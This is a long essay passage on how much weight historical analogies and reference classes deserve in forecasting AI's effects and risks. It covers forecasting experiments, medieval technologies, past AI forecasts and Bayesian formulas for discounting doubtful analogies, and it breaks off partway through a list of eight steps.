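Analogies can influence people even when they are irrelevant, so a bad one can do harm. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. Both groups gave higher ratings when the description contained an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

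Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis. Incidental details, such as the name of the hall where a briefing took place, recalled the Second World War in some versions and Vietnam in others. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but they influenced what the students recommended.

The earlier samples were tiny, and later work suggests that the effect on predictions is small. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein ran four experiments with 1,282 participants in all for *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (2022). In the first two, participants read that either harshness toward Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938 had helped cause the Second World War. They then read an article describing American policy toward Iran as either tough or conciliatory, and estimated what Iran would do over the next five years. The other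 two experiments used Italian action against Islamic State and the Catalan independence referendum.

Across the four experiments, the historical lesson shifted predictions by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Among participants who knew less about the current situation, the shift was about 0.24, still small. But the shift did not depend on whether people thought the two situations were alike, so asking people whether they find an analogy convincing may not reveal whether it has affected them.

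In one respect, these experiments are closer to the AI debate than the conflict study is, because they concern political questions with uncertain answers and an audience that mostly lacks expert knowledge. But they measured how much a story persuades people, not whether it makes their views more accurate. Politicians have a reason to use analogies whether or not analogies make people's views more accurate. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* reports experiments in which analogies raised the American public's confidence in its leaders' foreign policy decisions.

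### Many cases instead of one

Green and Armstrong warn against relying on one case. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

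Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a whole reference class worked better for private-equity investments than a few cases the investor already knew. In a second test, they forecast film revenues from past films, weighted by their similarity to the new one. These forecasts were better than those from regression models, which is some support for judging similarity carefully instead of treating every member of a class alike.

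McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar exercise. A private-equity team worked out step by step how an investment would develop and expected a return of about 50 percent. The team then filled in a table of comparable investments and saw that its estimate was more than double what the most similar ones had earned. The article doesn't report what the investment eventually returned, so the exercise is better evidence that the team was optimistic than that the comparison was accurate. The head of a film studio told McKinsey that he usually compared a new film with one earlier film, and never with more than two.

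Investors and studios have hundreds of completed deals and films to draw on, and they learn within a few years whether they were right. The closest equivalent for AI is forecasting how well a new model will sell or how quickly a company will adopt it.

Large construction projects take longer and provide the most extensive practical record. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads, with no improvement in seventy years. He attributes the overruns partly to optimism and partly to planners who understate costs to win approval. His remedy, reference class forecasting, is to find a class of similar completed projects, work out how far their results varied, and place the new project within that range. According to *Survival of the Unfittest*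 (2013), planners first used it in 2004 for a proposed Edinburgh tram line initially estimated at £320 million, and later for London's £16 billion Crossrail.

In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 107 major projects to see whether the method had worked. In Britain, which made it compulsory, the average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. British projects also finished within budget more often than planners had aimed for, while projects in the United States, where the method was never widely adopted, finished within budget less often than that target.

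Part of this improvement is arithmetic. A railway that costs £138 million on a budget of £100 million has overrun by 38 percent. If planners instead budget £131 million, the same cost is an overrun of only 5 percent. The forecast is much better, which is what matters here, but the railway is no cheaper. Park acknowledges that a generous budget may even encourage a builder to spend more. The comparison also relies on an older Treasury review for the earlier British figures, because the government had not kept the original records.

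Forecasting from a good reference class did not prevent a bad cost estimate for HS2, Britain's high-speed railway. In May 2026 the transport secretary put the cost of finishing it at between £87.7 billion and £102.7 billion, against an earlier budget of £35–45 billion in 2019 prices. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable*, argues that planners applied a correction for past overruns to a starting estimate that was much too low. He runs the firm that supplied the correction, so he has an interest in blaming the starting estimate. An official review blamed the size of the correction, and both explanations could be right.

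Railway projects are closer to AI than football players are, because they take many years and involve large sums and political pressure. But a planner can look up hundreds of finished railways. Flyvbjerg himself warns that the method may miss outcomes with no historical precedent and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and both warnings apply to AI catastrophe.

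Training people to use comparison classes also seems to help. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, entered a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in several techniques, including looking for comparison classes. Over four years the trained forecasters were between 6 and 11 percent more accurate than the untrained ones. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most of the business studies, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. Most of the questions were about politics and resolved within a year.

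### What a medieval forecaster could have foreseen

The effects of a major technology can take centuries to appear, and no experiment runs that long. In 1973, Congress had just created an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. Lynn White, whose stirrup thesis had by then been seriously challenged, used his presidential address to the American Historical Association that year to ask how well such an office would have done in the Middle Ages.

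His best example is the cannon, which appeared in Florence in 1326. An assessor would have compared it with the trebuchet, a giant sling powered by a falling counterweight. During the siege of Montségur in 1244, one trebuchet threw a forty-kilogram stone at the walls every twenty minutes, day and night, for weeks. Early cannon were expensive, slow and inaccurate. Their powder separated during transport, and gunners had to remix it before battle at some risk. According to White, any rational report would have concluded "Stick to the trebuchet" for the next hundred years.

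Armies nevertheless switched to cannon, and by 1400 had largely given up trebuchets. White's explanation, which he offers only as a probable one, is that rulers liked the noise, the flash and the prestige of owning such an extravagant weapon. Founders, chemists and gunners needed decades more to make the cannon as effective as the trebuchet. The imagined assessor would therefore have been right for a long time about which weapon worked better, but wrong about which one rulers would buy and where the technology was heading. The change was less complete than White implies, since a list of equipment for a great siege, which he cites in a footnote, still has eight trebuchets alongside 128 cannon.

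Eyeglasses show how a sound forecast can fail for reasons outside the technology. Someone in the area of Pisa and Lucca invented them in the 1280s, and they let ageing clerks, lawyers and teachers go on working. An observer could have predicted that younger men would wait longer for promotion and resent it. But death rates rose in the early fourteenth century, even before the Black Death, and posts opened up faster. White thinks that eyeglasses had the expected effect but that the deaths hid it.

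The spinning wheel had the longest chain of effects. It reached Europe in the thirteenth century and made yarn cheaper, so people bought more linen shirts, sheets and towels. A good cloth merchant might have predicted that. An exceptional assessor might also have seen that more linen would mean more rags, and that rags were the best material for paper.

White doubts that anyone at the time could have gone further. A large Bible on parchment needed the skins of two or three hundred animals. Once paper was cheap, the scribe's wages became by far the largest cost of a book, which gave inventors a reason to mechanise writing, so on this account Gutenberg's press depended on the spinning wheel.

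The later steps in White's argument are less secure than the earlier ones. His only price comparison is from Bologna in 1280, when paper was already six times cheaper than parchment but the wheel was still fairly new to Europe, so it is unclear how much of the difference the wheel had caused. He admits that he has no proof that paper kept getting cheaper relative to parchment.

In these cases the direct effects were fairly easy to predict, but those that depended on fashion, epidemics or other inventions were not. White found the same with knitting. The mothers who made the first knitted clothes knew the clothes would keep babies warm, but could not have guessed that better survival might change how parents felt about small children. If AI is similar, forecasters should be better at predicting which tasks it can perform than how it will change politics or family life.

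White's cases can't show how often forecasts fail, because he says he chose them to illustrate different kinds of complexity, not at random. That choice favours inventions with surprising consequences. He also invented the forecasts he judged, already knowing how things had turned out. Even hindsight can be unreliable. White treated the late arrival of printing in Muslim countries as a deliberate rejection by leaders who sensed that cheap books would threaten them, though he conceded that nobody had yet studied what Muslims said about the press.

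He concluded that history can supply questions but no solutions, because its events don't repeat. Assessors of his time counted costs and benefits, and he wanted them to give at least as much attention to things they could not measure, such as vanity in the case of the cannon. This is sensible advice. It would have given people in 1326 a reason to ask whether rulers would put prestige before accuracy, though they could not have learned the answer from it.

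### Dewar's forecast of the internet

An actual forecast tests an analogy more fairly than an imagined one. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press* (1998), James Dewar of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew heavily on Eisenstein and used the history of printing to predict the effects of networked computers. He argued that printing had let one person reach many and the internet would let many people reach many others, so its effects could be as profound. He expected unintended consequences to dominate, and thought the winners and losers might not be clear for decades. He recommended leaving the internet unregulated and experimenting with policy, because he believed societies that had regulated printing had suffered for it.

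His emphasis on many people communicating with many others was impressive in 1998, years before social media became popular. But he arrived at it by noticing how networked computers differed from printing, so the analogy deserves only part of the credit.

The forecast of unintended consequences also came true. Few people in 1998 expected free classified advertisements to wreck the finances of local newspapers, or a site for college students to become a channel for foreign propaganda. But nearly every widely used technology has unintended consequences, and Dewar did not specify these. His forecast of a long delay has held up too, since people still disagree after 28 years about what the internet has done to democracy, but it is similarly hard to refute.

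The claim about regulation, that a country that controls an information technology will fall behind, has been the least accurate. China has censored its internet extensively and blocked many foreign services, yet it has built some of the world's largest internet companies and many of the leading open AI models. Censorship has reduced its citizens' freedom, and China might have done even better with an open internet, but its record is still not what the claim would lead us to expect. The historical evidence for the claim was already weak, because its most famous example, the Ottoman ban on printing, probably never existed in the form people describe.

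The printing analogy was also a poor guide to how concentrated the internet would become. Presses spread to some 200 cities within fifty years under many independent owners, whereas a handful of companies came to control most online search and social networking.

Dewar gave no probabilities and few dates, so nobody can score his forecasts. On a generous reading, his general expectations were right but his policy lesson was doubtful. Using printing to forecast AI today will probably give similar results, with some useful warnings about surprise and delay but little about which surprises to prepare for.

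### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts about AI itself now have a record too. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, because specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that had resolved. Three concerned scores that AI models would reach on standard tests, and a fourth asked whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. Both groups had thought all four results unlikely:

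| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and so did the superforecasters, by a wider margin. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, ten years late. The four questions are not independent tests, however, since anyone who underestimated the field in general would get them all wrong.

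Later panels made similar mistakes. In a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, 46 experts on biological risk and 22 superforecasters typically estimated that AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030. When researchers ran the test that spring, an OpenAI model already matched the team. The forecasts in Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers weren't very reliable either, since they moved 13 years in a single year. In the 2022 survey, researchers thought it as likely as not that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

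Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected predictions for 2025 from several hundred people. Their typical forecasts were fairly close for test scores but far too low for the leading AI companies' revenue.

How well base rates predict AI progress depends on which one a forecaster uses. Someone who started from the usual pace of technological change, or from the many failed predictions in AI's past, would have expected too little. Another option was to extend the record of AI progress itself. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend from one hour gives about seven hours by November 2026. METR also noted that the doubling time over the year or so before the report was closer to four months, which gives about 32 hours. The best public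 models reached up to 27 hours, though on a newer and harder set of tasks. So the shorter, more recent record gave the better forecast, contrary to the usual advice to prefer more data.

The tournament can't isolate the effect of base rates, because the specialists also knew more about AI. Still, the sceptical superforecasters who later explained their reasoning said the world usually changes slowly, and that assumption made their forecasts of AI's abilities less accurate.

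The same assumption has worked much better for adoption. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Nearly a decade later, American hospitals were short of radiologists. Software had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but someone who knew how slowly hospitals change would have forecast the profession's future better than someone who knew only about the software. The modest effects of AI on company profits in 2026 fit the same pattern.

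Assuming slow technical progress can also be right in other fields. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with clean electricity and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

None of the resolved questions was about a catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no connection between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of long-run risk. We therefore can't use the record to tell whose estimate of the danger to trust. But it is relevant to when the danger might come. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study thought AI far more dangerous over the next thousand years than over this century. If their confidence about this century depended on expecting AI's abilities to improve slowly, they now have a reason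 to raise their estimate for it, even if they don't change their longer-run estimate.

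## Calculating the weight of a doubtful analogy

People can use probability theory to give a doubtful historical example partial weight, as long as they are willing to put rough numbers on their doubts. When they learn that a favourite example may be unreliable, they tend instead to drop it or to keep using it with an apology.

The calculation uses odds instead of percentages. A conclusion with a probability of 30 percent has odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Evidence multiplies the odds by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a factor of 5 raises odds of 0.43 to 2.14, a probability of 68 percent.

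### A formula for a single analogy

Three numbers describe an analogy that someone offers as evidence, and not just to suggest a question:

- h is the probability that the historical claim is true, including what it says about causes.
- m is the probability that the pattern carries over to AI if the claim is true.
- L is the Bayes factor the analogy would have if the claim were true and the pattern did carry over.

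Call the analogy valid if the claim is true and the pattern carries over, which has probability hm. The formula rests on an assumption about how often people offer invalid analogies. They offer them equally often whether or not the conclusion is true, and as often as they would offer a valid one if the conclusion were false. Call that common probability q. By the definition of L, people offer a valid analogy with probability Lq when the conclusion is true. If hm is also the same whether or not the conclusion is true, then:

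- When the conclusion is true, the probability of hearing the analogy is hm × Lq + (1 − hm) × q.
- When the conclusion is false, it is hm × q + (1 − hm) × q, which is just q.

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the effective Bayes factor:

1 + hm(L − 1)

An analogy that is certainly invalid gets a factor of 1, and one that is certainly valid gets the full L. Multiplying L by hm to discount a doubtful analogy is a mistake. With h = 0.1, m = 0.3 and L = 5, it gives 0.15, which would turn a doubtful argument for a conclusion into strong evidence against it.

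The table applies the correct formula to a conclusion with a prior probability of 30 percent, meaning its probability before anyone mentions the analogy. L is 5 throughout, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| h | m | Effective factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.12 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.08 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.16 | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 68% |

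The stirrup thesis might get an h of 0.1, since Martel's army seems to have relied little on cavalry, while the claim that electricity's gains came slowly partly because factories had to be redesigned might get 0.9. Because h and m multiply, a low value for either leaves the analogy with little weight. Even if the history is certainly right, a 0.05 chance that it carries over gives only 34 percent.

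*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) breaks down scientific risk assessments in much the same way, multiplying the probabilities that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. The middle term is conditional for the same reason that m is. Asking whether a pattern carries over makes sense only if the pattern existed.

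L is harder to set than h or m, and it depends on how the writer chose the case. A writer who can search all of history for a valid example will probably find one whether or not the conclusion is true, so L will be close to 1. It will also be close to 1 if the source case turned out as everyone already expected. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) proves something similar for physics. Physicists can't get close enough to black holes to test for the radiation they are thought to emit, so they look for its equivalent in laboratory fluids. According to the paper, these experiments teach physicists less about black holes when they are already confident about the physics of the fluid.

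The assumption about invalid analogies may also be too generous, because bad analogies are often easier to find than good ones. Suppose people offer invalid analogies three times as often as they would offer a valid one for a false conclusion. The strong analogy (h = 0.9, m = 0.6) then takes the probability to 48 percent instead of 58, and the weak one (h = 0.1, m = 0.3) takes it to 31 percent instead of 32.

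To treat reassuring analogies the same way as alarming ones, the calculation must use "no harm" as the conclusion. If the probability of some harm is 30 percent, the odds of no harm are 7 to 3. A strong reassuring analogy multiplies those odds by 3.16, which lowers the probability of harm to 12 percent, while a weak one lowers it only to 28 percent. Keeping harm as the conclusion and setting L to one-fifth would give 20 percent for the strong analogy, because this also changes the assumption about how common invalid analogies are.

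### What a historian's criticism should change

Suppose someone has already accepted an analogy when a historian objects to it. Historians seldom prove a claim false outright, so the person needs a rule for a partial change of mind. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey supplied one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes as extending ordinary updating to evidence that is less than certain. For a historical claim H and a conclusion C, Jeffrey conditionalisation says:

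new P(C) = P(C given H) × new P(H) + P(C given not-H) × new P(not-H)

Suppose the conclusion has a probability of 0.5 if the historical claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.6 should give the conclusion a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.42. If criticism of the claim lowers its probability to 0.1, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.32.

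The ten-point fall is the drop in belief in the claim (0.5) multiplied by the difference the claim makes to the conclusion (0.2). Someone who says the story was "only an illustration" implies that this difference is tiny, in which case the story should not have raised their estimate. Even if the claim were completely refuted, the conclusion would still be 30 percent likely, because the other reasons for believing it would remain.

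Trpin explains that the usual defence of the rule is a proof that anyone who updates differently can be led to accept a series of bets that is bound to lose money. But the rule applies only if the criticism leaves the 0.5 and the 0.3 unchanged, a requirement known as rigidity. Criticism of the Ottoman printing ban might change them. Evidence that printed Arabic books went unsold casts doubt on the ban, and it also suggests that demand for a new technology can be weak. If that lowers the 0.3 to 0.25, the probability of the conclusion is 27.5 percent.

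Jeffrey's rule and the formula for a single analogy give nearly the same results. With L = 5 and m = 1/3, a historical claim that is certainly true would raise a 30 percent prior to 50 percent, as in the example. At h = 0.6, the formula gives 44 percent and Jeffrey's rule gives 42 percent. At h = 0.1, they give 33 and 32 percent. The formula's results are slightly higher because it treats hearing the analogy as weak evidence that the history is right. A popular book about AI provides almost no evidence about Frankish cavalry, so Jeffrey's rule is the better choice once historians have examined the claim. Using both on the same analogy would count it twice.

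Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, use Jeffrey's rule to analyse the evidence for a drug tested only on rats. Success in rats makes success in a human trial more likely, and that expectation, though uncertain, supports the hypothesis that the drug works in people. On the measure they propose, an analogy can never support a hypothesis more than direct evidence does. This fits their guess that almost any patient would choose a drug that cured 80 percent of people over one that cured 95 percent of rats.

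Ordinary Bayesian updating sets no such limit. They construct a case in which indirect evidence raises a probability by 0.053 and direct evidence raises it by only 0.048. A large study of a very similar case can be more informative than a tiny study of the right one, so this result isn't obviously a problem, though they count it as one. Surveys of how firms use AI should usually count for more than the history of electrification because they are better evidence, not because of a general rule.

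### Many analogies from one source

Advocates often respond to doubts about one example by adding more examples. An analogy that multiplies the odds by 1.12 is almost worthless alone, but ten independent ones would together multiply the odds by 3.1 and raise a 30 percent prior to 57 percent.

The examples in an argument about AI are rarely independent, though. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent estimates. So the n estimates are worth as much as this many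 independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources count as about 1.8 independent sources, and a hundred count as just under 2. For the ten weak analogies, this gives a combined factor of 1.12 to the power 1.8, or 1.23, which raises a probability of 30 percent only to 34 percent. This result is an approximation because the formula is for errors in estimates, not Bayes factors.

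Examples can depend on one another. Writers may have taken them from the same book, or from books that repeat the same original. Modern accounts of Bayezid's ban on printing seem to go back to André Thevet, so twenty of them provide little more evidence than one. The cases can also be linked, as Cortés's and Pizarro's conquests were. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how to combine the opinions of experts who share information, and most people who write about AI and history share much of theirs.

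Even ten historically unrelated cases all depend on the same assumption, that their pattern carries over to AI. Suppose the historical evidence is so strong that the conclusion would be certain if the pattern carried over, but its probability would stay at 30 percent if it didn't. If the probability of carrying over, m, is also 0.3, the conclusion has a probability of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 percent. More historical evidence can't raise that figure, which would increase only if evidence about AI raised m.

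### Borrowing from past cases at a discount

Sometimes a forecaster has a count of past cases instead of a single story. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they use an old trial to help interpret a new one with somewhat different patients. One of their tools is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data (how probable those data are for each possible success rate) to a power a between 0 and 1. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* explains that a power of 1 uses the old data in full and a power of 0 ignores them.

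For successes and failures the arithmetic is easy. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials* starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and adds the discounted counts to it. The expected success rate is then:

(1 + a × successes) / (2 + a × cases)

If 8 of 10 past cases had some outcome, giving those cases full weight produces an estimate of 9/12, or 0.75. A weight of 0.2 produces 2.6/4, or 0.65, because the ten cases now count as only two. The lower weight also raises the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.21, so new evidence moves the estimate more. If three relevant episodes involving AI all turn out the other way, the estimate falls to 0.60 if the old cases had full weight, and to 0.37 if they had a weight of 0.2.

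According to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, the main criticism of the method is that the weight is hard to choose. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, relate the weight to how much cases really differ. They measure this with I², the share of the variation between studies that comes from real differences rather than chance. The weight is (1 − I²)/(1 + I²), so if real differences account for two-thirds of the variation, the weight is 0.2. The formula assumes normally distributed errors and is only a rough guide for counts of historical episodes. Still, people may find it easier to discuss how much technologies differ than to pick a weight directly.

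Their main example is a trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease. The trial enrolled only 20 patients, so the researchers also used observational data on 70 others. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups, the 70 patients counted as 26. The borrowed evidence was therefore worth slightly more than the trial, which Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter's measure rules out. Combining the two sources made the range of plausible effects about a third narrower, though the range still included the possibility of no benefit.

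The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, also describes a mixture prior. This is a weighted average of a prior based on the old data and one that ignores them. The weight can stand for the probability that the old data apply at all, which makes it closer to hm than the power prior's weight is. If the old data show 8 successes in 10 cases and have a 0.2 probability of applying, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.55, compared with 0.65 from a power prior with the same weight. New cases also change the probability that the old ones apply. Three AI episodes with the opposite outcome would cut it from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

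Giving a biased list less weight does not remove the bias. Suleyman's 24 general-purpose technologies all spread worldwide. At full weight, they give an estimated probability of 0.96 that another such technology will spread, and at a weight of 0.2 they still give 0.85. Both estimates leave out the technologies that failed to spread. For this reason, the FDA wants companies to set rules in advance for selecting old studies and to show that they did not choose studies for their favourable results.

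### When a failed example should lower belief

Under the formula for a single analogy, a worthless example doesn't change how confident we should be in the conclusion. But a weak argument sometimes makes people more doubtful of its conclusion, and this can be reasonable.

In *Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), 95 students judged whether a university should admit a boy called James to study mathematics. When his maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the students' ratings of him fell. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met him once a term. They raised his ratings when they followed the teacher's strong praise of his mathematics. The students seem to have reasoned that a teacher who could have praised his mathematics would have done so. A weak argument can count against its conclusion only if silence about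 better evidence is less likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the effect with 723 people in a game. Two contestants could see five sticks, and each showed one to a judge to convince the judge that the sticks were long or short on average. About two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When a contestant showed weak evidence, these participants' judgments shifted against that contestant, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others averaged 50.1.

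A failed historical example should lower belief in a conclusion only if the person offering it knew the history well, wanted to persuade, and would have used a better example if one existed. Suppose such an expert would have a sound example 80 percent of the time if the conclusion were true and 50 percent of the time if it were false. Failing to produce one then has a Bayes factor of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which lowers a 30 percent prior to about 15 percent.

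Most writers on AI don't meet these conditions. Suleyman is an expert on AI companies, not on the eighth century, and he may well have picked the stirrup because it makes a good story. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether better examples exist. If a specialist had spent years looking for small inventions that remade governments and found only the stirrup, we would have good reason to doubt that there are better ones.

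### Whether the numbers are invented

One objection is that nobody can measure h, m or L. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Someone could do that here by choosing inputs that give the answer they want and presenting it as a calculation.

The best protection is to try a range of inputs. For the stirrup thesis, with h between 0.05 and 0.2 and m between 0.1 and 0.5, a 30 percent prior rises to at most 38 percent. People can disagree considerably about the inputs and still agree that the analogy adds little. For a better analogy, with h between 0.7 and 0.95 and m between 0.3 and 0.8, the result is between 44 and 63 percent. This doesn't settle much, but it shows that the disagreement is mainly about whether the pattern carries over. For the same reason, the FDA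 expects drug companies to repeat their analyses with other reasonable priors.

L needs the most scrutiny. With h = 0.1 and m = 0.3, raising L from 5 to 50 raises the result from 32 percent to 51 percent, so an unreasonably large L can give even a very weak analogy substantial weight. It is hard to see how a single episode picked from the whole of history could justify a factor of 50.

Philosophers also disagree about whether any formal model can capture good analogies in general. John Norton doubts it, and *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* defends "quasi-formal" models as a compromise. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter describes a formal model in which, oddly, believing that two systems are more alike can reduce the support that one system gives to a hypothesis about the other. The formula used here avoids that fault, since a higher m always adds weight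 when L is above 1, but it is still a simplification.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against the 30 percent prior, which the formula takes as given. No government should adopt a policy because this arithmetic produced 32 percent. But the arithmetic can show that the analogy added only two percentage points. People who refuse to use numbers still have to decide, more vaguely, whether a story has changed their minds a little or a lot.

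### Low weight and high stakes

A weak warning can be worth acting on if the danger is great enough. High stakes lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, but they don't make the analogy any stronger.

Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss of £100 billion. On a simple comparison of expected costs, it is worth paying for if the probability of the loss is above 1 percent. Suppose also that a weak analogy multiplies the odds of the loss by 1.12. Someone who starts at 30 percent would move to 32 percent, but should pay for the measure either way. Someone who starts at 0.95 percent would move to 1.06 percent, so the analogy would change the decision, but this close to the threshold the expected cost of a wrong decision is small. Someone who starts at 0.01 percent would stay far below the threshold. So a weak analogy can almost never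 justify a precaution that wasn't already justified.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that high stakes lower the bar for taking a warning seriously, and compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle. Engineers who warned NASA before the 1986 launch had no large statistical trials to draw on either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that people have to work with rough expert judgements when doing nothing is one of the options. That is a fair reply to anyone who would wait for precise probabilities. But the engineers had examined the shuttle itself, whereas an analogy from medieval history supports a warning about AI only if it carries over to AI.

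A familiar worry about this kind of reasoning is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone claims a harm so enormous that even a minute probability of it seems to demand action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from minute. Ord and colleagues answer a related worry, that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. If there is no plausible way for the pencil to affect the risk of catastrophe, dropping it is as likely to prevent one as to cause one, so the expected losses cancel out. Precautions against AI can also do harm, so the harm they might cause must be compared with the harm they might prevent.

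Doubt about an argument can raise an estimate of danger as well as lower it. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Their real example is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Its safety case included an estimate of less than two in a billion per year, from an argument of about 30 steps. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument relied too much on the Earth's survival, which anyone alive to check would have to observe. The corrected estimate was even lower, but the flaw had gone unnoticed even though people were trying hard to be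 careful.

Reassuring arguments from history are far less secure than that one. Suppose the record of past technologies suggests a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, the argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound, and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if it isn't. The overall figure is 0.8 × 0.1 percent + 0.2 × 5 percent, or about 1.1 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The same calculation lowers extremely high estimates. If someone argues from the fate of the Neanderthals that disaster is 99 percent certain, the argument has the same 80 percent chance of being sound, and the chance of disaster is 30 percent if it isn't, the overall figure is about 85 percent.

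## A procedure for using history in AI strategy

Putting a number on an analogy does little good if the person choosing the number hasn't studied the history. Long before anyone applied it to AI, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May had a method for helping officials use the past more carefully. They taught a course on it at Harvard and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986).

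One of their cases began in early 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus resembling the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Health officials feared a repeat, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed a paralysing nerve disorder. By then, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

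Neustadt and May advise officials to begin by sorting what they believe into three lists: known, unclear and presumed. In 1976 officials knew that a new flu virus had killed one soldier and infected others at the base. It was unclear whether the virus would spread further. They presumed that because it resembled the 1918 virus, it would be as deadly. Neustadt and May then advise listing the similarities and differences between the present case and the past one. One difference was that doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that killed many flu patients. The lists would have shown how much of the case for vaccinating everyone at once depended on a presumption, though they could not have shown that the danger would pass.

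### Eight steps

A fuller procedure for AI can combine these lists with methods from other fields:

1. State the conclusion so that it could turn out false, and say what job the analogy does: raising a question, proving a possibility, illustrating a mechanism or estimating a frequency. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found that analogies did six jobs for the officials who took America into Vietnam, from defining the problem to judging whether a policy was morally right.
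2. Check the historical claim against current specialist work, including its critics. This is ordinary practice among historians, and Kathryn Schwartz's search for the Ottoman printing decrees is a good model.
3. List what is known, unclear and presumed, then the likenesses and differences, as Neustadt and May recommend.
4. Name the mechanism that should carry over, and look for it in AI. This is the causal requirement that Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha place on analogies.
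5. Write down which cases belong in the reference class before looking at how they turned out, then try at least two other classes. The first half follows the FDA's advice on borrowing from old clinical trials. The second half responds to the problem that Reichenbach and Hájek describe, that every case belongs to many classes.
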